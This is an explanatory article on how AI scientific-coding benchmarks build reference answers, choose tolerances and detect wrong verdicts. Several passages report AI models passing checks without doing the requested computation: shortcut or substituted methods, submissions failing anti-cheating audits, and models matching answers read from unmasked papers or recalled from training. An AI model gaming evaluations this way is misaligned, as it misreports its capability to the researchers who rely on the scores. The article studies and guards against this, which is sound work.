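# How benchmarks of AI scientific coding obtain reference answers

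## What is a reference answer, and why is one hard to get for scientific code?

A scientific coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks from physics, chemistry, engineering and similar fields that researchers use to measure how well an AI system writes programs that compute something. The system may be a language model that writes its program in one go, or an agent, which is a language model that can also run its code, read the error messages and try again. Researchers usually check whether the result is right by comparing it with a reference answer, which is a value, array, figure or verdict that the benchmark's makers already have. If the makers used a program to produce that answer, that program is called the reference solution. The quantity being compared, such as a temperature, a binding energy or the accuracy of a trained model, is called the observable.

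### One task from prompt to score

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives language models engineering problems to solve in COMSOL Multiphysics, including some about heat transfer. COMSOL is a commercial program for finite element analysis, which divides an object into a mesh of small cells and approximately solves the equations of physics over them. The prompt describes the object's shape, materials and boundary conditions, and states the quantity to compute. The model replies with a list of COMSOL commands, which the evaluators run. If the commands are right, COMSOL builds the object, solves the equations and exports a table containing the computed value.

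The makers withhold the reference answer, which is the target value, and the reference solution, which is a list of commands that produces it. To score a run, a second language model reads the exported table, checks that the number fits the description of the target and is not a default value, and extracts it. The evaluators then compute the relative error, which is the absolute difference between output and target divided by the size of the target. Mudur and colleagues regard one measure as the best sign that a problem is truly solved, and it counts only answers with a relative error below 10%.

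Suppose the observable is the temperature at one point of the object and the target is 320 K (an invented figure). A program that exports 325 K is off by 1.6% and passes, while one that exports 400 K is off by 25% and fails. A program that solves nothing and leaves the object at a room temperature of 293 K is off by 27/320, or 8.4%, so it would also pass if the error were the only check. This is a good reason to look for default values before computing any error.

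Problems of this kind take a lot of work to prepare. Mudur and colleagues checked by hand, for each of their 15 problems, that the description includes everything a solver needs and that following the steps faithfully leads to the target. They also took 200 more problems automatically from the same gallery of COMSOL tutorials, but most tutorials exist to demonstrate the software and end in a plot or a table, with no single number to check. On those 200, they could score only intermediate signs of progress, such as the share of commands that ran.

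### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models wrote code. They call the missing piece an "oracle", a term that a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, credits to William Howden. In a survey of the field, Patel and Hierons describe an oracle as the mechanism that predicts the expected outcome of a test and compares the actual output with it. Citing a 1981 paper by Davis and Weyuker, they add that testing assumes an oracle is always available. Often none is, and Weyuker (1982) addressed such cases in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. The later literature uses the name "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle,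 a human has to make that judgement.

A routine that sorts a list is easy to check, since anyone can see whether the list is in order. Scientific code is harder to check because people often write it to find out something nobody knows. A physicist writes a program to calculate the energy levels of a nucleus because no table lists them, which also means there is no independent source to check the output against. Comparing the output with an experiment helps only partly, because the measurement has its own error and a disagreement may come from the equations the physicist chose rather than from the code.

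Mistakes are also hard to notice. In *PRBench*, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce physics papers, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that errors in coding a formula (a wrong sign, a missing normalisation factor) often raise no exception. The program runs to the end and its output looks plausible.

How common is the complaint? *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, found that 30% of the primary studies it covered reported oracle problems as a challenge. It also lists what scientists do instead:

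- they compare with a pseudo-oracle, meaning a second program written separately for the same job;
- they try cases that have an analytical solution, or simplified data;
- they compare with experimental results and measured values;
- they rely on professional judgement.

Each of these has a weakness. Two programs can share a mistake if their authors learned the method from the same textbook, and a case simple enough to solve with pencil and paper may never touch the part of the code with the bug in it. The review mentions a newer technique as well, metamorphic testing, which needs no known answer at all. The tester changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is predictable. In a linear heat problem, for instance, doubling every heat source while the boundary stays at zero must double the temperature everywhere, and a program that violates the rule is wrong whatever the true temperatures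 are. (One that obeys it may still be wrong, of course.)

Some fields avoid this problem. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast these systems with formal theorem proving, where a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically, so no reference proof is needed. Simulations have no equivalent check, so benchmark makers mostly get round the oracle problem by choosing tasks whose answer somebody already has. This makes scoring possible, but it limits the tasks to solved problems, while research code is most useful on unsolved ones.

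### Where the answer comes from, and how the output meets it

Checking a program against the "ground truth" depends on where the reference answer comes from and how the program's output is compared with it. Either can go wrong without the other. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited a well-known benchmark problem by problem and found that correct programs failed because the stored answer was wrong or impossible to reproduce, or because the comparison was too strict for the method or required a convention that the prompt had never specified.

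Reference answers commonly come from four sources. One is experts, who write a solution and store its outputs, as scientists did for *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Hu and colleagues audited. FEABench also belongs in this group, but its reference solutions are derived from a software maker's tutorials.

The answer can also come from a published result. For PRBench, physicists picked papers whose main findings depend on computation and repeated each computation themselves. After another expert checked the numbers against the paper, the physicists stored them as the reference answers.

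A third option is to construct a problem whose answer is known beforehand. The most common version is the manufactured solution, in which the problem's maker writes down a formula for the answer and derives the equation's source term and boundary data from it. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) used such problems for 270 of the 290 tasks in the main set of its benchmark, PDEViBench.

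When no single value can serve as the reference answer, experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge, either a person or a language model, applies it. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) requires a manuscript as well as computed quantities or processed data. The physicists who contributed its tasks wrote the criteria, some of which cover things that can't be checked against a stored number, such as the correct use of key references. A benchmark can also combine sources of reference answers. PRBench, for example, includes its reference numbers in a rubric that also has criteria for the code.

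### The comparison rule

Two floating-point numbers from different programs are rarely identical, so the comparison needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct. The usual rule, in the form that NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, gives for its function isclose, is

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

where a is the output and b the reference answer. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance in the units of the observable. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the reference answer, so the allowance grows with the number. NumPy's defaults are atol = 10⁻⁸ and rtol = 10⁻⁵. For an array the rule applies to every element in turn, and the companion function allclose demands that all of them satisfy it.

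For the target of 320 K, the defaults give an allowance of 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × 320 = 0.00320001 K, so an output of 320.002 K passes and one of 320.01 K fails. Under FEABench's 10% cutoff, anything strictly between 288 K and 352 K passes. That window is about ten thousand times as wide for the same reference answer.

A relative tolerance also depends on where the scale has its zero. The target of 320 K is about 47 °C, and ten per cent of it is 32 degrees in kelvin but 4.7 degrees in Celsius. The program that left everything at room temperature (20 °C) is off by 27 degrees, so it passes in kelvin and fails in Celsius.

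Small numbers cause another problem. NumPy's documentation warns that the default atol is unsuitable for values far below one, and shows that 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ count as close. One electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so if the task is to compute a single electron's energy in joules and the task's author leaves atol at the default, a program that returns zero passes. Setting atol to zero fixes this, but then a reference answer of exactly zero can be matched only by an output of exactly zero. The rule is also asymmetric, because rtol multiplies only |b|. With rtol = 0.1 and atol = 0, an output of 100 passes against a reference of 111 (the difference is 11, the allowance 11.1), but an output of 111 fails against a reference of 100.

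Other comparisons treat the array as a whole. Linghu and Wang use the relative L² error, ‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the grid, and for manufactured solutions they accept errors up to 0.01. This allows larger errors at individual points. On a grid of 16 by 16 points where the true field equals 1 everywhere, a program that is right at 255 points and off by 0.15 at the other has a relative L² error of 0.15/16, or 0.0094, and passes, although it would fail an element-by-element comparison with NumPy's defaults.

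### Wrong verdicts

A check can accept a run in which the program did not do the requested computation (a false pass) or reject a run whose computation is correct (a false fail). The 293 K program would produce a false pass if nobody looked for default values. A correct program would produce a false fail if its result differed from the reference answer in the twelfth digit and the check required agreement to fourteen digits.

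Some benchmarks now count suspected false passes separately. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), whose tasks are physics simulations on graphics processors, defines correctness as the share of tasks whose submission builds, runs and passes every numerical check on public and hidden inputs. Its pass rate counts only those submissions that also pass a set of anti-cheating audits. Any difference between the two figures comes from submissions that passed the numerical checks but failed an audit.

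Method substitution means using a different method, usually a simpler one, from the one the task asked for. Method substitution in a program does not always lead to a false pass verdict, and a false pass can occur without it. A program that substitutes a method correctly fails if its result is far from the reference answer, and a program that prints a memorised number may pass without using any method. Substitution causes a false pass when the result is close enough to the reference answer. Linghu and Wang cite a study in which a program replaced plane stress with plane strain, two different ways of reducing a solid to two dimensions, and produced a plot indistinguishable from the reference.

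A benchmark's policy partly determines how much a programmer can change the method before the change counts as a substitution. In their main experiment, Linghu and Wang gave their agent a guide that prescribed a finite-difference scheme, but they still credit a program that solved the equation numerically by another scheme. A benchmark meant to test that particular scheme could not credit such a program.

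### Why two correct programs disagree

Correct programs do not always agree to the last digit, for several reasons. If they did, the tolerance could be zero and most of these difficulties would be smaller.

The most basic difficulty is rounding. Computers usually store a real number to about sixteen significant digits, and the order of operations can change the last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A long calculation contains millions of such steps. Hu and colleagues found a test with a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves room for only a few rounding errors. They report that every correct implementation failed tests of this kind.

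Programs that use random numbers differ far more. A Monte Carlo calculation estimates a quantity by averaging over random samples, and halving its error takes four times as many samples. Fixing the seed, the number from which the random sequence starts, does not help much, because two correct programs may draw from the same sequence in a different order. One SciCode problem is to compute the energy of a helium atom by diffusion Monte Carlo, and its original test depended on one particular random sequence. Hu and colleagues replaced that test with a check that the mean energy lies within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of helium's ground-state energy. Qiu and colleagues also set a tolerance for each task, looser for Monte Carlo than for deterministic calculations.

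When a program solves an equation on a grid, its error also depends on the spacing of the points and on the numerical scheme. In one experiment by Linghu and Wang, 16 programs for a problem of flow, diffusion and reaction all missed the tolerance on a 16 by 16 grid but, unchanged, all met it on a 31 by 31 grid. Whether the misses were false fails depends on whether one thinks the task required that accuracy on the coarse grid. In another experiment, 24 of 128 programs matched the reference answer to within 10⁻¹⁰, closer than expected given the method's error, because they solved a system of equations equivalent to the one behind the reference. Such close agreement showed that the programs had made the same approximation as the benchmark's makers.

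Differences in conventions and software versions can also cause correct code to be marked wrong. Householder QR, a standard linear algebra algorithm, splits a matrix into a product of two others, Q and R. Flipping the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are right, but Hu and colleagues found a stored answer that accepted only one of them. They also graded every program under two versions of the NumPy and SciPy libraries and counted it as correct if it passed under either. For each model, this added between 7 and 9 of 287 subproblems to those counted as correct, all of which had failed only because of version incompatibilities.

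The tolerance has to be at least as large as differences of this kind, or the test will fail correct programs. It also has to be smaller than the error of the nearest wrong program. In the invented heat problem, the tolerance must stay below 8.4% to reject the 293 K program. A tolerance that low will still pass correct programs if their results vary by half a per cent between meshes, but it will fail some of them if the results vary by ten per cent. When correct results differ by more than the error of the nearest wrong program, no choice of atol and rtol will separate the right programs from the wrong ones.

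## How do experts' own solutions become reference answers?

The most direct way to get a reference answer is to have an expert write the program, run it and keep the output, as Tian and colleagues did for SciCode. Several later benchmarks get their answers in the same way, but from programs that researchers had already published. In one of them, a coding agent prepares the published program before experts check it.

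### How SciCode's makers built a problem

SciCode draws mainly on scripts that scientists use in their own research, in 16 subfields from condensed matter physics to ecology. Many of the scripts had already produced results for published papers, which is some reason to trust them. Scientists rarely release such scripts, so a language model is less likely to have seen them in training.

The scientist who contributes a problem states the overall task, with its inputs and expected outputs, then splits it into steps, each a single Python function. For each step, the scientist writes a question, a function header that lists the inputs and outputs, and any necessary scientific background. The scientist also writes the reference solution, using only common packages such as NumPy and SciPy, and chooses inputs for the numerical tests. Each test stores its inputs and the output that the reference solution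 gives for them.

Numerical tests alone can only show that a program agrees with the scientist's script. If the script has a sign error, the stored outputs can be wrong too. Tian and colleagues therefore also had the scientists write domain-specific tests, which compare the program with a published result or an analytical solution. One example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that interact with their neighbours. Its analytical solution puts a phase transition at a temperature of about 2.269, in units of the coupling between neighbours, and a correct simulation must reproduce it.

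Three rounds of review follow. First, at least two scientists from the same field cross-check the question, the reference solution and the domain-specific tests. A scientist from another field then checks that the question gives everything a solver needs, such as the values of physical constants. In the last round, GPT-4 attempts the steps and the scientists study its mistakes. They redesign the numerical tests if a wrong program could pass them, and may revise the whole problem if the attempts reveal an ambiguity.

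This work produced 80 main problems with 338 steps. Half of the problems have three steps or fewer, and the longest has 15. Tian and colleagues set aside 15 problems (50 steps) for tuning prompts and used the other 65 (288 steps) as the test set. A model solves a main problem only if every step passes and the assembled program is also correct. When SciCode came out in 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.0% of the steps but solved only three of the 65 main problems (4.6%). Because every step must pass, one bad reference answer can make a whole problem unsolvable, and Hu and colleagues later found some bad reference answers in SciCode.

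### One step and its test

One SciCode problem concerns the Haldane model, which F. D. M. Haldane published in 1988. It describes electrons hopping on a honeycomb lattice, whose sites form two interleaved sets, A and B. The problem has three steps:

1. Write a function that returns the model's Hamiltonian, a 2 by 2 matrix whose eigenvalues are the energies an electron can have at a given momentum.
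2. Use it to compute the Chern number, an integer that counts how often the electron's quantum state twists as the momentum runs through all its values.
3. Repeat the second step over a grid of parameter values and return the results as an array.

The function in the first step takes the two components of the momentum, the lattice spacing, the hopping strengths t₁ (between nearest neighbours) and t₂ (between next-nearest neighbours), a phase φ and an on-site energy m. At zero momentum, the sines of the momentum are zero and the cosines are one, so the matrix is easy to work out by hand. Its diagonal entries are 6t₂ cos φ + m and 6t₂ cos φ − m, and both off-diagonal entries are 3t₁. With t₁ = 4, t₂ = 1, φ = π/2 and m = 1 (values invented for this example), its rows are (1, 12) and (12, −1). A numerical test would store these inputs and this matrix, run the AI model's function on the inputs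 and compare the four entries with the stored ones.

The domain-specific tests for this problem instead check that, when m is zero, the Chern number is 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ. The scientist also plotted the Chern numbers for three choices of the hopping strengths. The plots resemble the one in Haldane's paper, and they do not change with t₁, as the theory predicts.

### Choices that the prompt does not state

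A physicist could solve the first step correctly and still fail its numerical test, because the reference solution lists the A and B sites in a particular order. If the physicist lists them the other way round, the rows of the matrix become (−1, 12) and (12, 1). Swapping the labels has no physical effect, so the energies are still ±√145, or about ±12.04, and the Chern number stays the same. The reordered matrix would fail an entry-by-entry comparison, but a program built on it would pass the domain-specific test of the Chern number.

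The question and the function header do not specify the order of the sites or which set of sites gets +m. The scientific background contains the full formula, which settles both points, but SciCode's standard setting does not give the background to the AI model. In the second step, the question does not specify which of the physical model's two energy bands to use, and the bands have opposite Chern numbers. Most physicists would use the lower band, which the electrons fill first, but a program that uses the upper band gets every sign wrong.

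Anyone who writes a reference solution has to settle every detail, including those that make no difference to the science, such as the order of the sites, the sign of the phase and the layout of the output array. When the benchmark's makers store the solution's output as the reference answer, they store these choices too. The programmer may not notice making them, and a reviewer from the same field is likely to have the same habits. SciCode's second round of review uses a reviewer from another field to catch choices that the problem statement leaves out.

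When Tian and colleagues added the background to the prompt, the share of main problems Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved rose from 4.6% to 12.3%. They take such gains as a sign that models lack scientific knowledge. The background can also contain conventions that the problem leaves out, as it does for the Haldane model, so part of the gain may come from models no longer having to guess them, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

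### Masking functions in published code

For *SciReplicate-Bench*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) took reference solutions from code that researchers had published with their papers, instead of asking anyone to write new ones. They made 100 tasks from the repositories of 36 natural language processing papers, all from 2024. For each task, they moved an algorithm into its own function and removed all sources of randomness. The system under test receives the function's header, the passage of the paper that describes the algorithm, the whole paper with the works it cites, and the rest of the repository. It must write the function, and the function's output must match the stored results on all ten test cases.

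The reference solution here is essentially the code written by the paper's own authors. A match shows that the new function does what their code does on ten inputs, but their code may differ from what the paper describes. Xiang and colleagues compared every function with the paper and listed what the description left out or contradicted. The omissions included protection against division by zero, how to split the data, when to stop early, and settings such as the batch size.

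They then gave this list to three models, each working as an agent. DeepSeek-V3 went from 22 to 47 solved tasks out of 100, which removed about a third of its failures. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 17 to 22, and o3-mini (at its low reasoning setting) from 18 to 22. Some of the listed details appeared elsewhere in the paper, where a more careful reader would have found them. The gain therefore overstates the effect of choices the authors never wrote down, but missing information was clearly a large part of the difficulty for DeepSeek-V3.

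*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling. Twelve experienced researchers chose the papers, got each repository to run and dropped those whose errors they could not fix. They matched an algorithm in the paper to its code, masked that function and kept the original in a "golden file". They ran the original code to record about three pairs of inputs and outputs per function, and other people reviewed the result. The comparison depends on the task. For an optimisation task, it is the difference between two numbers, while for a task about prompts, the output has to reach a minimum BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

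A function that goes wrong only on unusual inputs can pass all three test cases. To check how reliable the tests were, Yan and colleagues also had people read the programs. When GPT-4.1 answered a single prompt, 12 of its 28 programs passed the tests, but the readers considered only 9 completely correct. When o4-mini worked as an agent, 10 programs passed and the readers judged 11 completely correct. The readers' judgments weren't fully reliable either, since they sometimes accepted an unfamiliar solution because it looked plausible.

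Yan and colleagues list ScienceAgentBench (2025), whose tasks concern data-driven discovery, among the paper-based benchmarks that do not place their tasks inside a repository.

### Removing a module from working software

Large scientific packages come with tests that their developers use to check that changes have not broken anything. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses these tests in 244 tasks from six packages, including PySCF for quantum chemistry and OpenMM for molecular dynamics. Most of the tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a package's code. The reference solution is the change that the maintainers accepted, and solutions are checked with the tests that came with that change. The benchmark includes a pull request only if its tests failed on the old code and passed on the new.

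For the Einstein Toolkit, a package for simulating black holes and other relativistic systems, they deleted a source file from one of the package's modules and asked the agent to write it again. The deleted file is the reference solution, but they tested the new file by putting it into the package, running the project's own test simulations and comparing the results with reference data that the project already stores. Matching results show that the package behaves as it did before, at least in those simulations. They did not compare the two files directly because there are usually several good ways to write the same function, such as adding up a series from one end or in pairs.

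Domain experts then reviewed every task's tests. They added cases to catch superficial fixes that could have passed, and removed checks that forced the agent to use one particular implementation. Duston and colleagues still call such test suites "imperfect scientific oracles", because they often check approximate conditions for correctness rather than physical or mathematical rules that must always hold.

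One of the deleted files sets up two black holes whose throats join in a wormhole, a solution of Einstein's equations that Charles Misner published in 1960. The module's documentation gives the main quantity, the conformal factor ψ, as a sum:

ψ = Σ 1/sinh(μ₀n) · 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μ₀n))²), for n from −N to N

This formula cannot be evaluated as written, because the term for n = 0 divides by sinh(0), which is zero. The terms for negative n also come out negative, although each represents a positive mass. The reference code sets the n = 0 term to 1, its limiting value, and in effect uses the absolute value of sinh. In one attempt, a model set that term to 0 and kept the minus signs, and the largest value of one component of the metric (the quantity that defines distances in space) came out as 2.26 instead of 80.18. Changing two lines of the program made the results accurate.

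A physicist can derive what is missing here, but not which set of sites the Haldane solution lists first. Far from the black holes, every term except the n = 0 term shrinks towards zero, so ψ approaches the n = 0 term, which must be 1 for space to be flat there. It is therefore fair to fail a program that gets this wrong.

### Having an agent rebuild the code

Old research code is often difficult to run, and Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, gave much of the repair work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their 57 tasks come from computational imaging, in which a program reconstructs an image from indirect measurements, as a CT scanner does from X-ray readings. Every task starts from a peer-reviewed paper with open code and goes through five stages:

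1. The agent debugs the original repository until it reproduces one figure or number from the paper or from the original code.
2. The code is divided among standard files for preprocessing, the physics of the measurement, the solver and the plots.
3. A run of the reorganised program from start to finish supplies the final image and all the intermediate results, which go into storage.
4. Every function gets a unit test, based on a recording of its inputs and outputs during that run.
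5. The agent drafts a description of the task, a plan and a tutorial, and an expert checks these and the code against the publication.

One expert built each task, and a second from the same field verified it. If they disagreed, they revised the task until both were satisfied. Of the twelve experts, two for each of six fields, nine were senior PhD students and three had PhDs.

Chen and colleagues thus store much more than a final value, and they use the recorded data at two levels. One part of the benchmark tests single functions. For deterministic functions, the relative tolerance is between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻², depending on the task. For functions that use random numbers, the test compares only statistical properties and the shape and type of the output. A function that passes does what the expert's version does. A model is less likely than in SciCode to fail because it used different conventions,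 since it receives the reference plan and the test file along with the function's header, although not the recorded data.

The other part asks for the whole reconstruction, and the reference solution's scores set the minimum standard. The evaluators compare the agent's image with a stored one, either the true image or a baseline reconstruction, using two measures. The normalised cross-correlation, which is higher the more closely the patterns in the two images agree, must be at least 0.9 times the reference solution's. The normalised root mean square error may be at most 1.1 times the reference solution's. If the reference solution had a correlation of 0.95 and an error of 0.20 (invented figures), an agent would need a correlation of at least 0.855 and an error of at most 0.22. An image that passes is therefore nearly as good as the published method's, whatever method the agent used.

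### Six programs written by hand

Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, chose six problems and wrote the reference solutions by hand. PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving equations on parallel computers, and Satish Balay, one of the benchmark's makers, is the first author of the PETSc manual. The problems range from exchanging data between processors to two-dimensional fluid flow. The handwritten programs supply the reference outputs, each with a tolerance suited to the problem.

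These prompts deliberately omit some information. One prompt does not mention that its system of equations is stiff, which means simple time-stepping methods need extremely small steps to remain stable. An expert would recognise the stiffness and choose an implicit method. The omission is reasonable because whoever solves the problem can work out the stiffness from the equations, and leaving it out does not change the true solution.

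A program must first compile, run without crashing, handle memory safely and follow the library's basic rules of use. It then gets an accuracy score of e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative error and τ is normally 10⁻³. At that τ, an error of 0.1% scores 0.37 and an error of 1% scores almost zero. The total score combines accuracy, running time and eight quality evaluations, six of which a language model judges.

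Zhang and colleagues added the quality evaluations because a correct number doesn't measure how well a program uses the library. Their three models often produced correct programs that handled errors with the CHKERRQ macro, which PETSc deprecated in 2022. Of the 29 programs that passed the gates, 20 received a low score of 0.30 for error handling. Comparing outputs with the reference would have missed this problem. The judge's scores are less certain than the numerical ones. A second language model rated 12 of the programs, and its totals differed from the first model's by an average of only 1.1 points out of 100, but nobody has yet compared either judge's scores with those of independent PETSc experts.

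### What the work costs, and what a language model can take over

Expert labour limits the size of these benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues spent about 12 hours on each of 36 papers, or 432 hours in total and a little over four hours per task, even though the reference solutions already existed. SciCode's rules require at least two reviewers from the same field and one from another for each of 80 problems, so its first two rounds alone took at least 240 reviews. Yan and colleagues say their benchmark is hard to enlarge because annotators need PhD-level expertise. AInsteinBench is the largest of the group, and the packages' maintainers had written most of its solutions and tests before work on the benchmark began.

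Some benchmarks give part of this work to language models. Claude Code did most of the routine engineering for Imaging-101, and LMR-Bench used language models to help write unit tests. Setting up an old software environment is tempting to delegate because it takes more patience than judgement, and the result can be checked by seeing whether the program reproduces the published figure.

Reorganising the code and writing tests is riskier. If the agent drops a normalisation factor while moving code between files, and the tests are recorded from the reorganised program, they will contain the wrong values and the program will pass them all. Chen and colleagues accept a task only after the reference solution passes every test, but this cannot reveal an error that the solution and the tests share. Finding such an error requires a comparison with something outside the program, and for this they rely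 on the two experts, who read the code and check the results against the publication. But a paper contains a limited number of figures, and an error that barely affects them could survive.

A reference written by a language model may also favour models from the same family. The systems that Chen and colleagues evaluate include Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude Code itself. If Claude models tend to choose the same array layouts and default settings, they will more often match code that Claude Code reorganised, even if they are no better at imaging than other models. One could test this by having another company's agent prepare some of the same tasks and checking whether the ranking changes.

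Using a language model to look for weaknesses in the tests carries less risk, since the scientist still writes the reference solution. In SciCode's last round, GPT-4's attempts gave the scientists an easy source of wrong programs to try on their tests. Duston and colleagues likewise searched model-written patches for shortcuts that passed the tests. This method finds only the mistakes that the chosen model makes, and a later model may make others. It is also a poor way to find conventions that the question leaves unstated, because a model that has learned the usual convention makes the same assumption as the scientist.

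## How are published results turned into reference answers?

A published paper already contains numbers that somebody computed, so it can supply reference answers even if nobody writes a new program. Suppose a machine learning paper prints an accuracy of 79.4%. A benchmark's maker runs the authors' released code and gets 79.1%, because a software library has changed since. An expert who writes the method again from the paper's description gets 78.6%. (All three figures are invented.) Any of these could become the reference answer, depending on what the benchmark's makers do:

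- they rerun the authors' code and store its output;
- they take the number printed in the paper as the target;
- they reimplement the paper and store the output of their own program.

PRBench uses reimplementation by physicists, which is the most work because an expert has to do the whole job that the agent will later attempt. Experts who have their own program can store the data for a whole curve where the paper prints only a plot, or a value to ten digits where it prints two. Most benchmarks built from papers either rerun code or copy printed numbers, both of which take less work.

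### Rerunning the authors' code

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" of code and data that other people can easily run. They chose 90 capsules from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. They ran each one on the website, opened its results folder and wrote questions about some of the outputs, such as a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10, the correlation between two quantities in a plot of indoor air quality, or the label of an axis. They then reproduced every capsule by hand three times and took the reference answers from those runs.

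There are 181 questions, between one and eight per paper, and an agent has to answer all of a paper's questions correctly to pass. At least one question per paper has an answer that is hard to guess, such as an open-ended number.

The same questions appear at three levels of difficulty, and a correct answer shows something different at each. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right number in it. At the middle level, it also has to run the code, but is given a ready-made software environment and instructions. At the hardest level, it gets a README file and has to install the software and work out the right command itself. A correct answer at the hardest level shows that the agent can get someone else's code to run, which is often difficult, but the agent doesn't write the method at any level.

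Siegel and colleagues say they measure whether an agent reproduces the code's output, not whether the paper's results are correct. So if the code has a bug, the buggy output is still the right reference answer.

In 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed 21% of the hardest tasks. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark.

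### When the code gives a different number each time

For 17 of the 181 questions, the answer changes from run to run. Siegel and colleagues accept an agent's answer to such a question if it falls inside a 95% prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The standard formula, which assumes that the results follow a normal distribution, is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

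where n is the number of runs, m their mean and s their standard deviation. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is large when there are few runs. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean.

If three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The 95% prediction interval is then 0.82 ± 4.303 × 0.01 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 0.82 ± 0.05. Any answer from about 0.77 to 0.87 passes, although the three runs differed by only 0.02. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.82 ± 0.024, and a very large number would give 0.82 ± 0.02, so more than half of the three-run interval's width comes from having so few runs. A program with a mistake that lowers its accuracy to 0.78 would pass under the three-run interval but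 fail under the ten-run interval.

Three runs can also make the target too narrow. If all three happen to give 0.82, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so a correct run that gives 0.83 fails.

Some results vary too much between runs for an interval to be useful. Siegel and colleagues rejected a capsule that printed a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. From those two runs, the interval formula gives 0.60 ± 3.96, a range that includes every possible probability. They made low variance one of their conditions for including a capsule.

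### Asking authors about their own papers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests more than rerunning code, which an agent can do without understanding the method. Agents get the manuscript of an astrophysics paper, the data and a computing environment, and have to write the analysis themselves. The benchmark has 111 tasks from 20 peer-reviewed papers, and most tasks were written by an author of the source paper. Astrophysics suits this approach because much of the work is purely computational and much of the data is in public archives.

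One of the easiest tasks uses a table of stars from Gaia, a space telescope. The agent has to count the stars that meet four conditions:

- the parallax (the small apparent shift that reveals a star's distance) is positive;
- the parallax is more than five times its error;
- the table lists a radial velocity;
- the star lies within 250 parsecs of the Sun, measured in the plane of the Galaxy.

The reference answer is 864,268. A program that measured the distance in three dimensions instead of in the plane would return a different count, so a match is good evidence that the agent read the conditions correctly.

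The hardest tasks would take an expert several weeks. In one, the agent has to rebuild the force calculation of Abacus, a program that simulates how matter clusters under gravity, and compare its forces with those from a high-precision method called Ewald summation. The reference answer is the median fractional error, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Because this figure is rounded to two digits, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about 4.5% either way. The particles are also placed at random, which adds more variation, so a tolerance of 1% would fail many correct programs.

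For this reason, Ye and colleagues asked the authors to supply the tolerances. An author has usually recomputed the result many times and knows how much it varies. But each tolerance still depends on one person's judgement, and an author who has used only one program may underestimate how much the result from another correct program would differ.

Many tasks ask for several related values, such as an estimate and its 90% interval, and all of them must be within tolerance. Ye and colleagues then average the scores by paper. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% and the worst, o4-mini, scored 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches 39% if only the best of several attempts is counted, so there are many tasks it can do but doesn't do reliably.

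Ye and colleagues also tried a less laborious way of making tasks. They took 11 more papers written with ShowYourWork, a system that recomputes the results whenever the manuscript is compiled. A language model proposed up to ten tasks per paper, and experts kept 58 after review. With ShowYourWork, the printed number and the code's output come from the same process, which removes one common source of disagreement between them.

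### Hiding the answer

A number printed in a paper is a convenient reference answer, but an agent may be able to match it without computing anything, either by reading the paper or by remembering the number from training.

Ye and colleagues mask the manuscripts so that they don't reveal the answers. They split each manuscript into chunks of about a paragraph and have a language model copy each chunk word for word, but replace the target numbers with a mask. They give the model the tasks and answers so it can identify what to hide. They then prompt a language model to search the masked text for anything the first pass missed. They also remove the figures. The whole process costs less than five dollars per paper.

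They also measured what happens without masking, and how often a model can guess the answer when it cannot run code. In the test without code, each model had to submit its best guess for every task.

| Model | Score with masked manuscript | Score with unmasked manuscript (one run) | Correct guesses without running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | 6.0% |
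| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | 8.3% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | 8.0% |

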